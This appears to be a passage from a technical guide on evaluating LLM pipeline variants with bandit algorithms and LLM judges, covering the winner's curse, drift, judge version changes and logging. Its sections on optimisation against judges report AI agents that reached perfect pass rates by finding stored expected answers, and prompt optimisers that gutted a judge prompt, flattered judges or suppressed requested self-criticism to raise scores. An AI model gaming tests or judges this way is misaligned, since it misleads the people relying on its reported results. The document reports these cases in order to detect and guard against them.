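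A long list also causes trouble when the judge is perfect. Suppose a team tries a number of variants that are all truly 70% correct, scores each on 50 tasks of its own, and picks the one with the highest pass rate. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 10 such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it. So the best of 10 looks about 10 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 16. (The exact figures for pass-or-fail scores are 9.7 and 15.3.)

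*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, calls this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and with the variance of the errors. The way the team runs the test matters too:

| How the team scores the variants | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 separate tasks each | 10 points | 16 points |
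| The same 50 tasks for all | 8 | 13 |
| UCB1, averaging 50 tasks each | 8 | 13 |
| 200 separate tasks each | 5 | 8 |

The second row assumes that task difficulty accounts for 40% of the variance, as in the earlier example, and affects all variants equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. The UCB1 row is a rough estimate from the equal-index calculation. UCB1 gives extra trials to a variant that scores high by chance, about 80 instead of 50 for the luckiest of 100, and these bring its average closer to its expected score.

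If the variants are equally good, picking a lucky one does no harm unless the team compares its score with a score that luck hasn't inflated. Suppose the current solver has passed 75% of several thousand tasks. The best of 100 variants will seem to beat it by 11 points but will actually be 5 points worse.

### What a retest repairs

Running the winner on fresh tasks and using only the new results removes the overstatement caused by luck. On 200 fresh tasks, the winner's measured pass rate will average 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Pooling these results with those from the original 50 tasks would still overstate the pass rate of the best of 100 variants by about 3 points. If the team retests the top five and picks the best again, the new winner's score will also be too high on average, by a little under 4 points if the five are equally good.

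Retesting with the same judge doesn't remove its bias. Suppose the 100 variants are still all 70% correct, but the judge overrates some and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 50 tasks each, the winner will score about 21 points too high. About 13 of those points are luck and will disappear on fresh tasks. The other 8 come from the judge's bias toward that variant and will reappear on every new set of tasks, so only audits can reveal them.

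*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example where an analyst chooses a treatment with one part of the data and evaluates it with another. The statistical model is accurate overall but wrong where data are sparse, and the chosen treatment lies in that sparse region. The whole predicted benefit is therefore illusory, even though the analyst split the data correctly.

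### Pools that an optimiser refills

An automatic prompt optimiser usually works in a loop.

1. Score the current prompt on a set of tasks.
2. Show a language model some of the failures and ask for several new versions.
3. Score the new versions on the same tasks.
4. Keep the best one if it beats the current prompt, and go back to step 2.

GEPA, an optimiser that appears in two of the studies below, keeps a pool of prompts instead of just one. *RRSI* (2026) calls the reuse of tasks in such optimisation loops adaptive, because each new candidate depends on earlier scores from the same tasks.

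A simple model shows how this differs from choosing once. Suppose new variants differ from their parent with a standard deviation of about 1 point in true quality and 2 points in judge bias, and the team has enough scores that noise is negligible. The best of 10 then scores 3.4 points above the parent, of which only 0.7 is real. With a fixed list, the process ends there, but if the winner becomes the parent of 10 more variants, the next round adds the same amounts again. After five rounds, the judge score has risen by 17 points and true quality by 3. Real rewrites are often worse than their parent, so real progress is slower, but bias still contributes more than quality to the rise in score whenever the variants differ more in bias.

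Refilling the pool can inflate scores even without a judge. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three kinds of task with known answers: classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the study measured accuracy separately on 600 tasks that the loop never used for selection. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. The loop's final score was higher than its accuracy on the unused tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

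GEPA's internal scores showed the same problem. These are its gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points, when it selected on 16 tasks:

| Task | Gain on the 16 tasks | Gain on unused tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking queries (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

GEPA's published accuracy gains were measured on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them. They do show that teams shouldn't judge progress by the optimiser's own log. With 256 selection tasks, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. The larger set didn't lead GEPA to better prompts, though, because each candidate took more evaluations to score and the optimiser could try far fewer.

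### A field study of optimisation against judges

The most detailed account of optimising against a judge's score is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), a field report on several months of automatic prompt optimisation in production. The work covered ten test suites, nine for contracts and compliance documents and one for code quality. Wahi sorts eleven types of failure into four groups: biased judgments, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference labels, and exploitation of the score.

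In one early case, the loop was optimising a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's error was the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. The optimiser proposed a prompt in which a placeholder replaced the scoring guide. The judge then returned text that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a rating of 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The automatic gate promoted the new prompt, and a human reviewer found the problem later.

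In another case, agents reported a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. The same agent setup scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the stored answers and the agents' file tools. On five other suites, the rate fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Cheating may not explain all of the difference, because removing the tools can also hurt honest work. In at least one of the runs without stored answers or file tools, some cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a file.

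Exploiting the judge didn't require access to any answers. One optimised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly in explanations, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more accurate at finding defects. In another case, a software fault had reversed some reference labels, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt because following them lowered the score. UCB1 would have treated any of these scores as ordinary rewards.

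Wahi also tried to repair the code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of changes to the scoring guide brought no improvement. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a rise from 23 to 28 matches on 54 repositories, and the original judge had 25, so the evidence that putting the reasons first helps is weak.

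The study shows that these failures happen but not how often. One author reports on their own systems, which all used one model family. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Human experts rated only 15 of the 54 code repositories, and a model calibrated on those ratings labelled the rest. Outside researchers cannot reproduce the figures because the systems are not public.

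### Prompts optimised against flawed rewards

A controlled experiment can measure both the true reward and the proxy, the imperfect score the optimiser receives. Wahi traces this kind of measurement to work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022, in which a reward model's score kept rising while an independent measure of quality declined.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, did this for prompts in November 2026. They used GEPA to write instructions for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings with flawed rewards. Both rewards run from 0 to 1. These are the results for the highest-scoring prompts:

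| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Half the questions contain a wrong hint, and following it earns the reward | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Users with false beliefs | Agreeing with trusting users earns the reward | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word puzzles | The judge reads the model's criticism of its own answer | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The range in the first row covers six kinds of hint. The true reward in that row is low partly because a model that always follows the hints can answer at most half the questions correctly. The word puzzles are closer to an ordinary pipeline. The model had to list possible flaws in its answer, and the judge saw that list, so prompts that discouraged self-criticism scored better even though the users had asked for the list.

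Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for flaws, so these results show what it can find when instructed to. With ordinary instructions, GEPA exploited the exam hints almost as readily. In each of the other two settings, only one of nine runs produced prompts that exploited the reward more than 60% of the time. The optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Biddulph and Carroll suspect that safety training made these models less likely to exploit the reward. Safety training is not a reliable safeguard, because an optimiser can keep a prompt that exploits the judge without anyone intending it.

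Longer optimisation can lead to more reward hacking, where the score improves but the result doesn't. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents repeatedly revised a program to score better on visible tests, and researchers checked the results on hidden tests. The share of cases with reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Reward hacking can also become less common as new variants are created. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote the agents' own software and chose between versions using a grade separate from the feedback the agents saw while working. On 38 test cases from a type of task that the loop had not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions. The drop from 39% to 32% is only about three cases, and the experiment doesn't show which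 rewrites caused the decline. The results do suggest that keeping the selection grade away from the agents is worth trying.

### How well the safeguards work

The evidence is strongest for **hidden test sets**, at least as protection against lucky scores. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. The hidden test removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred tasks. Stricter rules for accepting new prompts, such as significance tests, did not reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored best.

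Wahi reports one favourable result from a 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that guided the optimiser and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The close match is weak evidence, because a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one.

Hidden tasks don't help if the judge that scores them has the same weakness. The prompt that copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly would have earned high marks on hidden tasks too. The team therefore needs to audit some hidden outputs or score them with an exact test. It should also check the hidden results rarely, because every choice based on them turns the hidden set into another selection set.

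**Fixed checks that override the judge** take little compute, but the evidence for them is modest. In Wahi's later system, ordinary code checks each proposed edit before a language model reviews it. The code limits the size of the edit, rejects instructions to fetch outside material, and confirms that the prompt still specifies the required output format. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection.

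In roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that passed both the code checks and the reviewing model but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the test suite caught them. The list also includes the gutted prompt, although Wahi says elsewhere that the automatic gate promoted it and only a human caught it. We don't know how much the checks improved the final prompts, because there was no comparison loop without them. They are still worth having because they use almost no compute, while one evaluation run on the 100-case suite used about 45 million tokens. At the very least, the software should never replace an unreadable verdict with an average score. It should ask the judge again and raise an alarm if that fails too.

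**Cases that no honest system can pass** are a good way to detect leaked answers. Wahi found this by accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer that demanded an absurd finding, so an honest agent could pass at most 46. The agents that reported 100% had passed this case too, which exposed them. This is only one incident, and an agent that cheated selectively could fail such cases on purpose.

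These cases should be graded by exact comparison, because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 would pass an honest wrong answer 30% of the time and set off a false alarm. The cases also cannot detect a prompt that only flatters the judge, since such a prompt gives no access to the stored answers.

**Several judges** help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this in August 2026. If the errors of J judges have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as precise as that of

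J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Averaging four such judges reduces the standard deviation of the error by about 18%, compared with 50% for independent ones. Enlarging the pool cancels this quickly. With normally distributed errors, the best of about 20 variants under the four judges looks as inflated as the best of 10 under one.

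Agreement between judges can't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel has the same limit as a single judge, because no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error all the judges share. Disagreement reveals only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

They also compared panels of up to five judges at picking one of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small model that was right 3% of the time. Panels of five picked a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems (10.0%), compared with 9 (7.5%) for the best single judge and 44 for a perfect selector. Averaging the judges' scores reduced the overstatement of the winner's score more clearly than it improved the choice of answer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did reliably better than a plain average.

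Their guarantees still hold when an optimiser reacts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors on the new candidates meet the same assumptions as before. An optimiser that has found a weakness shared by the judges breaks this condition, because it keeps producing outputs that they all overrate.

A team can also read the prompts, which it can't do with model weights. Biddulph and Carroll found that prompts which often caused exploitation usually described it in plain words. In the word-puzzle setting, having a language model delete the offending instructions cut the exploitation rate from 47% to 25% and raised the average true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. When the model was given only a general definition of exploitation, the rate fell only to 43%, because an instruction to leave out criticism looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know that users asked for criticism. In the other two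 settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. The reviewer should therefore see the task requirements along with the prompt.

### Adding new variants to a running bandit

New variants also use up trials. Suppose UCB1 has handled 10,000 tasks and the leading solver, with a pass rate of 0.80, has had 8,000 of them. Its index is 0.80 plus a bonus of 0.048. The team now adds a variant with a true pass rate of 0.70. After one trial, the new variant's bonus is 4.3. UCB1 will send it about 840 tasks, nearly all in a row, before its index falls to the leader's level. The pipeline will have about 84 fewer successes than if the leader had handled those tasks. Most later rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops were worse than the prompts they were meant to replace, so a team that admits every new prompt will often lose successes this way.

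Screening new variants on stored tasks avoids most of the loss. With 400 tasks, a variant's pass rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a deficit of 10 points will nearly always show, and the team can reject the variant before any user sees its output. But the stored set becomes less reliable as the team tests more variants on it. After 50 equally good variants have run on the same 400 tasks, the highest-scoring one will look 4 to 5 points better than it is. The team should therefore test that variant on fresh tasks and audit some of its outputs before letting it replace the current solver.

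## Drift, delayed scores and reporting the result

UCB1 gives every past score the same weight, so if a component gets worse after launch, its earlier, better scores still raise its average. A component can get worse when a provider updates the underlying model without notice, or when users start sending a different kind of task.

Suppose option A has 800 successes in 1,000 trials when its success rate falls to 50%, while option B succeeds on 70% of tasks. After m more trials, A's average is (800 + 0.5m) / (1,000 + m), which stays above 0.70 until m reaches 500. Choosing by average alone would therefore send the next 500 tasks to A, for 100 fewer successes than B would have had. If A had started with 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the switch to B would take 5,000 tasks.

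UCB1 shortens the delay because its exploration bonus is larger for B, which has had fewer trials. By the equal-index calculation, A still gets about 355 of the next 1,000 tasks, a loss of 71 successes. If the team noticed the change at once and restarted both records, A would get about 130 tasks and the loss would be 26 successes.

In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) simulated three options with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third option's rate rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB1 found the improvement quickly because it had rarely tried the third option, so that option's bonus was still large. After the rate fell, UCB1 was very slow to return to the first option. If bonuses are ignored, the third option's average would have needed nearly 8,000 more trials to fall to 0.5, and only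 5,000 rounds remained.

A chart of each option's recent average shows a large drop much sooner. The average over A's last 50 trials would be about 50%, give or take 7 points, compared with a track record of 80%. The chart is less useful for options that UCB1 rarely tries, since their last 50 trials may go back months.

### Forgetting old scores

Sliding-window UCB computes everything from the last w tasks:

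index = average reward in the window + √(2 ln min(t, w) / trials in the window).

Discounted UCB gradually reduces the influence of old scores by multiplying each score's weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after every task. It uses the weighted average instead of the plain one, and sums of weights instead of trial counts in the bonus. With γ = 0.999, a score loses half its weight in about 700 tasks.

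Both rules also eventually lose the evidence that an option is weak, so they have to keep testing it for as long as they run. This table uses the equal-index calculation to give rough losses over 100,000 tasks for two options with success rates of 0.80 and 0.70. In the last column, the better option's success rate falls to 0.50 halfway through.

| Rule | Successes lost, no change | Successes lost, one change |
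|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 170 | 4,350 |
| Window of 10,000 tasks | 880 | 1,000 |
| Window of 1,000 tasks | 2,500 | 2,550 |
| UCB1, restarted at the change | 170 | 240 |

A window protects against one large change in a long run with little loss of reward, but restarting at the right moment works far better. Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of about 2√(T ln T / number of changes), or roughly 2,100 tasks here. Their window is shorter than the better one in the table because they derive it from a worst-case bound.

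They also prove a lower bound on regret when conditions change. For any rule that meets the theorem's conditions, there is a changing environment where its regret is at least a constant times T divided by its regret when nothing changes. UCB1's regret grows only as ln T in stable conditions, so a rule like it has regret of at least order T / ln T in some changing environment.

A team can forget old scores by using periodic restarts, a sliding window or discounting. Wei and Srivastava (2021) show in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that all three achieve the best possible growth in worst-case regret when the total amount of drift is limited.

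Forgetting old scores suits quantities that change quickly, such as the load on the search providers that Chu and colleagues studied. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), bandits chose among ten models to play economic games, sometimes against opponents that also adapted. Simple forgetting rules (sliding-window and discounted) did no better there than ordinary Thompson sampling, but each selector had only one run of 300 rounds per setting, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

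### A changed component or a changed judge

A falling average may also mean that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchors, stored outputs with fixed human scores. A worse component cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge starts scoring them differently, the judge has changed.

1. Before launch, collect about 200 outputs with human scores, and record the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones.
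2. After every fifth live output, have the current judge score one anchor again.
3. Raise a judge alarm if the difference moves away from its starting value.
4. If live scores fall, wait for up to 300 more outputs before blaming the component, in case the anchors raise an alarm too.

Li tested this on chatbot responses by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed average scores by at most 0.07. The anchors revealed the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 outputs. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, they revealed it in four runs.

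A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores, which made the product look worse. The rule attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, but the rule is designed to report only the problem with the judge when both occur. A team therefore has to recheck the component after it has resolved the problem with the judge.

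The alarm also needs a test that allows for constant checking. Li found that the common method of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing changed. Li's own test, which stays valid however often someone checks it, raised one in 3%.

For a bandit, the anchors should include outputs from every option, so that they can also reveal whether the judge has started to favor one option. If the judge already scores every live output, scoring one anchor for every five live outputs adds 20% more judge calls.

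### Why a new judge version calls for rescoring

A change in the judge that lowers every option's scores equally can still distort a running bandit, because UCB1's averages mix old and new scores. Suppose option A has averaged 0.80 over 1,000 trials and a new judge version scores everything 0.10 lower. A variant added afterwards, with the same true quality as A, will average 0.70, while A's average will still be 0.75 after another 1,000 trials.

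Real version changes are rarely that uniform. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored the same research proposals with old and new versions of three open-weight models and compared each version's top 30%. Rerunning the same judge also changes some of the proposals in its top 30%, so the last column gives only the change beyond that.

| Judge | Main change | Top 30% replaced | Excess over a rerun |
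|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Scores rose by a third of a standard deviation | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Order changed, average hardly moved | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 59% | 14 points |

The new Gemma version was stricter with the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient with the strongest third. Subtracting one number from every new score cannot correct for this, because a good solver and a poor one would need different corrections. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, but then gave nearly all of them the same score. UCB1 would have learned almost nothing from those scores and divided the tasks about evenly.

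Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors first, with about 200 calls. They advise against using the judge if more than half its scores share one value, or if it barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. If the old and new judges' rankings match each other less closely than each judge's rankings match on a rerun, they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing part of their data. When they applied them to two later replacements of commercial models, the diagnosis was reasonable both times, but the anchors understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (0.45 standard deviations, against 0.73 on the full set).

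Rescoring is the safest choice for a bandit even when only the level of the judge's scores has changed. It takes one judge call per stored output and no solver runs. The team can rescore a random 200 outputs from each option and enter them as 200 trials. If it didn't keep the outputs, it should restart the bandit. Either way, earlier estimates of judge bias apply only to the old version, so the audits need new judge scores too. The team should test the new version on its own kind of task, because the Mistral version that failed on proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

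### Options that affect one another

In some systems, choosing one option changes what the others can achieve. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, November 2026) chooses among language models during an automated search for heuristics, which are short programs that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions to hard problems such as planning a delivery route. At each step, a model receives two earlier programs and writes new ones, which a test program then scores.

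This search breaks UCB1's assumptions in three ways:

- Only the best program matters, because the user keeps that one and discards the rest. A model that usually fails but occasionally finds something excellent can be worth more than a consistently decent one.
- One model's output becomes part of another's prompt, so a weak model may write the program that a strong model turns into a breakthrough.
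- Rewards shift as the programs improve, as they do in ShinkaEvolve.

BALLAD picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × estimated top score + λ × best score so far + α × recent credit + β × √(ln T / n).

BALLAD replaces UCB1's average with two terms, an estimated top score and the best score the model has actually achieved. To estimate the top score, it draws 200 random samples, with replacement, from the model's past scores, takes the best score in each, and uses the 90th percentile of those best scores.

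The credit term rewards a model for programs that others later build on. When a new program beats the median of the five best so far, BALLAD passes the excess back to the models that wrote its ancestors. It multiplies the credit by 0.9 for each generation and stops after four. BALLAD counts only credit from the last 25 rounds and divides the total by the logarithm of the model's number of trials, so that a model doesn't get a high value just from being used often.

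The last term is an exploration bonus. It uses the planned number of steps, T, instead of the number so far, so a model's bonus doesn't grow while the model goes unchosen.

Verma and colleagues tested BALLAD with four models on five problems. Lower results are better, and each is the average of three runs.

| Problem | BALLAD | Best single model | Most expensive model | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
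| Travelling salesman | 6.233 | 6.258 | 6.720 | 6.194 |
| Vehicle routing | 10.685 | 10.753 | 11.984 | 10.896 |
| Online bin packing | 1.483 | 1.574 | 2.510 | 1.640 |
| Offline bin packing | 204.693 | 204.750 | 204.781 | not tested |
| Graph edit distance | 4.789 | 4.792 | 4.941 | not tested |

BALLAD had a better average than each model used alone on all five problems, but its lead over the best of them was usually smaller than the variation between runs. UCB, with a reward based on improvement over the best programs so far, did best on the travelling salesman problem. The sliding-window version did worse than plain UCB on average over the three problems where both ran.

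The lead over UCB may also be luck. As the paper defines them, the first two terms of the index are practically the same number. A resample contains the model's best score at least 63% of the time, so the 90th percentile of the resamples' best scores is that same best score. Changing λ or moving the percentile to 70 or 99 should make no difference. Yet the results with these settings, averaged over three problems, ranged from 6.13 to 6.32, a range that includes UCB's average of 6.24.

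The savings are clearer. BALLAD cost about 65% less on average than always using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most expensive of the four models, partly because two of the others were free. It also found better programs. BALLAD cost 19% more on average than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was the best single model on four of the five problems. Its main value is that nobody had to know in advance to choose Flash-Lite. BALLAD has no regret guarantee, and Verma and colleagues say they know of no realistic model of the shifting scores from which to derive one.

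### Scores that arrive late

Pipelines often run many tasks at once, and some scores take minutes or days to arrive. UCB1's indices don't change until a new score arrives, so it keeps picking the same variant. In the first section's example, the indices after 30 trials were 1.503 for A, 1.525 for B and 1.547 for C. If 20 tasks start before the next score arrives, all 20 go to C, which has the lowest average.

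Delayed scores do limited damage in the long run. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that delays add a fixed penalty to the regret bound of UCB rules instead of multiplying it. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) shows that the penalty for UCB can be as large as the number of options times the delay, up to a constant factor. The penalty matters most for short runs with large batches.

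The simplest fix is to count a task as a trial when it starts, but compute the average only from scores that have arrived. Each assignment then immediately shrinks that option's bonus. In the example, the 20 tasks would split into 7 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. Thompson sampling also spreads a batch across the options, because it makes a new random draw for each task. Smaller batches help whichever rule is used.

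### Why the bandit's averages are biased

When the run ends, each option's average score in the log is biased downward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for common bandit rules, including UCB-type ones, when the number of tasks is fixed. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back down, while an option with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average tends to stay low.

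A small example shows the size of the effect. Two options with true success rates of 0.80 and 0.70 get one trial each, and a third trial goes to the option that did better, or to the first option if they tie. The expected value of the observed success rate is then 0.744 for the first option and 0.679 for the second.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for any fixed option:

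bias = −(covariance of the option's average and its trial count) / (expected trial count).

For UCB1 with the same two options and 1,000 tasks, the formula gives a bias of roughly −0.6 percentage points for the weaker option and almost none for the better one, so the gap in the log is slightly larger than the true gap.

Stopping when the results look good has the opposite effect. If a team tests an option that passes half its tasks and stops at the first pass, the measured pass rate will be 69% on average. Reporting only the winner also raises the figure, just as reporting the best of many variants does. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB, a rule that stops once one option has had far more trials than the rest, the winner's reported average is always biased upward.

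As with lucky variants, the remedy is to commit to the winner first, then run it on fresh tasks together with the component it would replace and audit some of the outputs.

A team that wants unbiased averages from live traffic can send 5% of tasks to an option chosen at random and average only those results. With two options and 10,000 tasks, this gives about 250 trials of each and loses about 25 successes if their success rates differ by 0.10. Reweighting UCB1's own choices can't produce unbiased averages, because the results so far fully determine its next choice and every other option has zero probability of being picked.

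### What to log

Most of the repairs above depend on information that a team can't recover later. The log should hold the following for every task:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Options offered, with exact model versions and prompts | Shows when a component changed or joined |
| Option chosen, and its probability if the choice was random | Allows fair averages |
| Trial counts and averages at that moment | Lets someone else reproduce the choice |
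| Task type, start time and time of the score | Reveals drift and delays |
| Full output, including crashes and timeouts | Allows rescoring |
| Judge version, prompt and raw verdict | Separates a changed judge from a changed component |
| Audit probability, and the result if there was an audit | Allows correction for judge bias |

Zhang and Yang set a good example by releasing all 14,882 judge calls, with model identifiers and raw outputs, and fixing the exact weights of each open model. For a commercial judge, the closest equivalent to fixing the weights is using a dated version name. The weights behind that name could still change, so regular checks on anchors are still necessary.

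The report should state the exploration constant, the number of tasks, how the team decided when to stop, and how many trials each option had. "UCB1 chose A" could describe a run in which B had 400 trials or one in which it had four. The report should take the pass rates from the fresh test and give their intervals and the test date, since the rates describe the components and the judge only as they were then.
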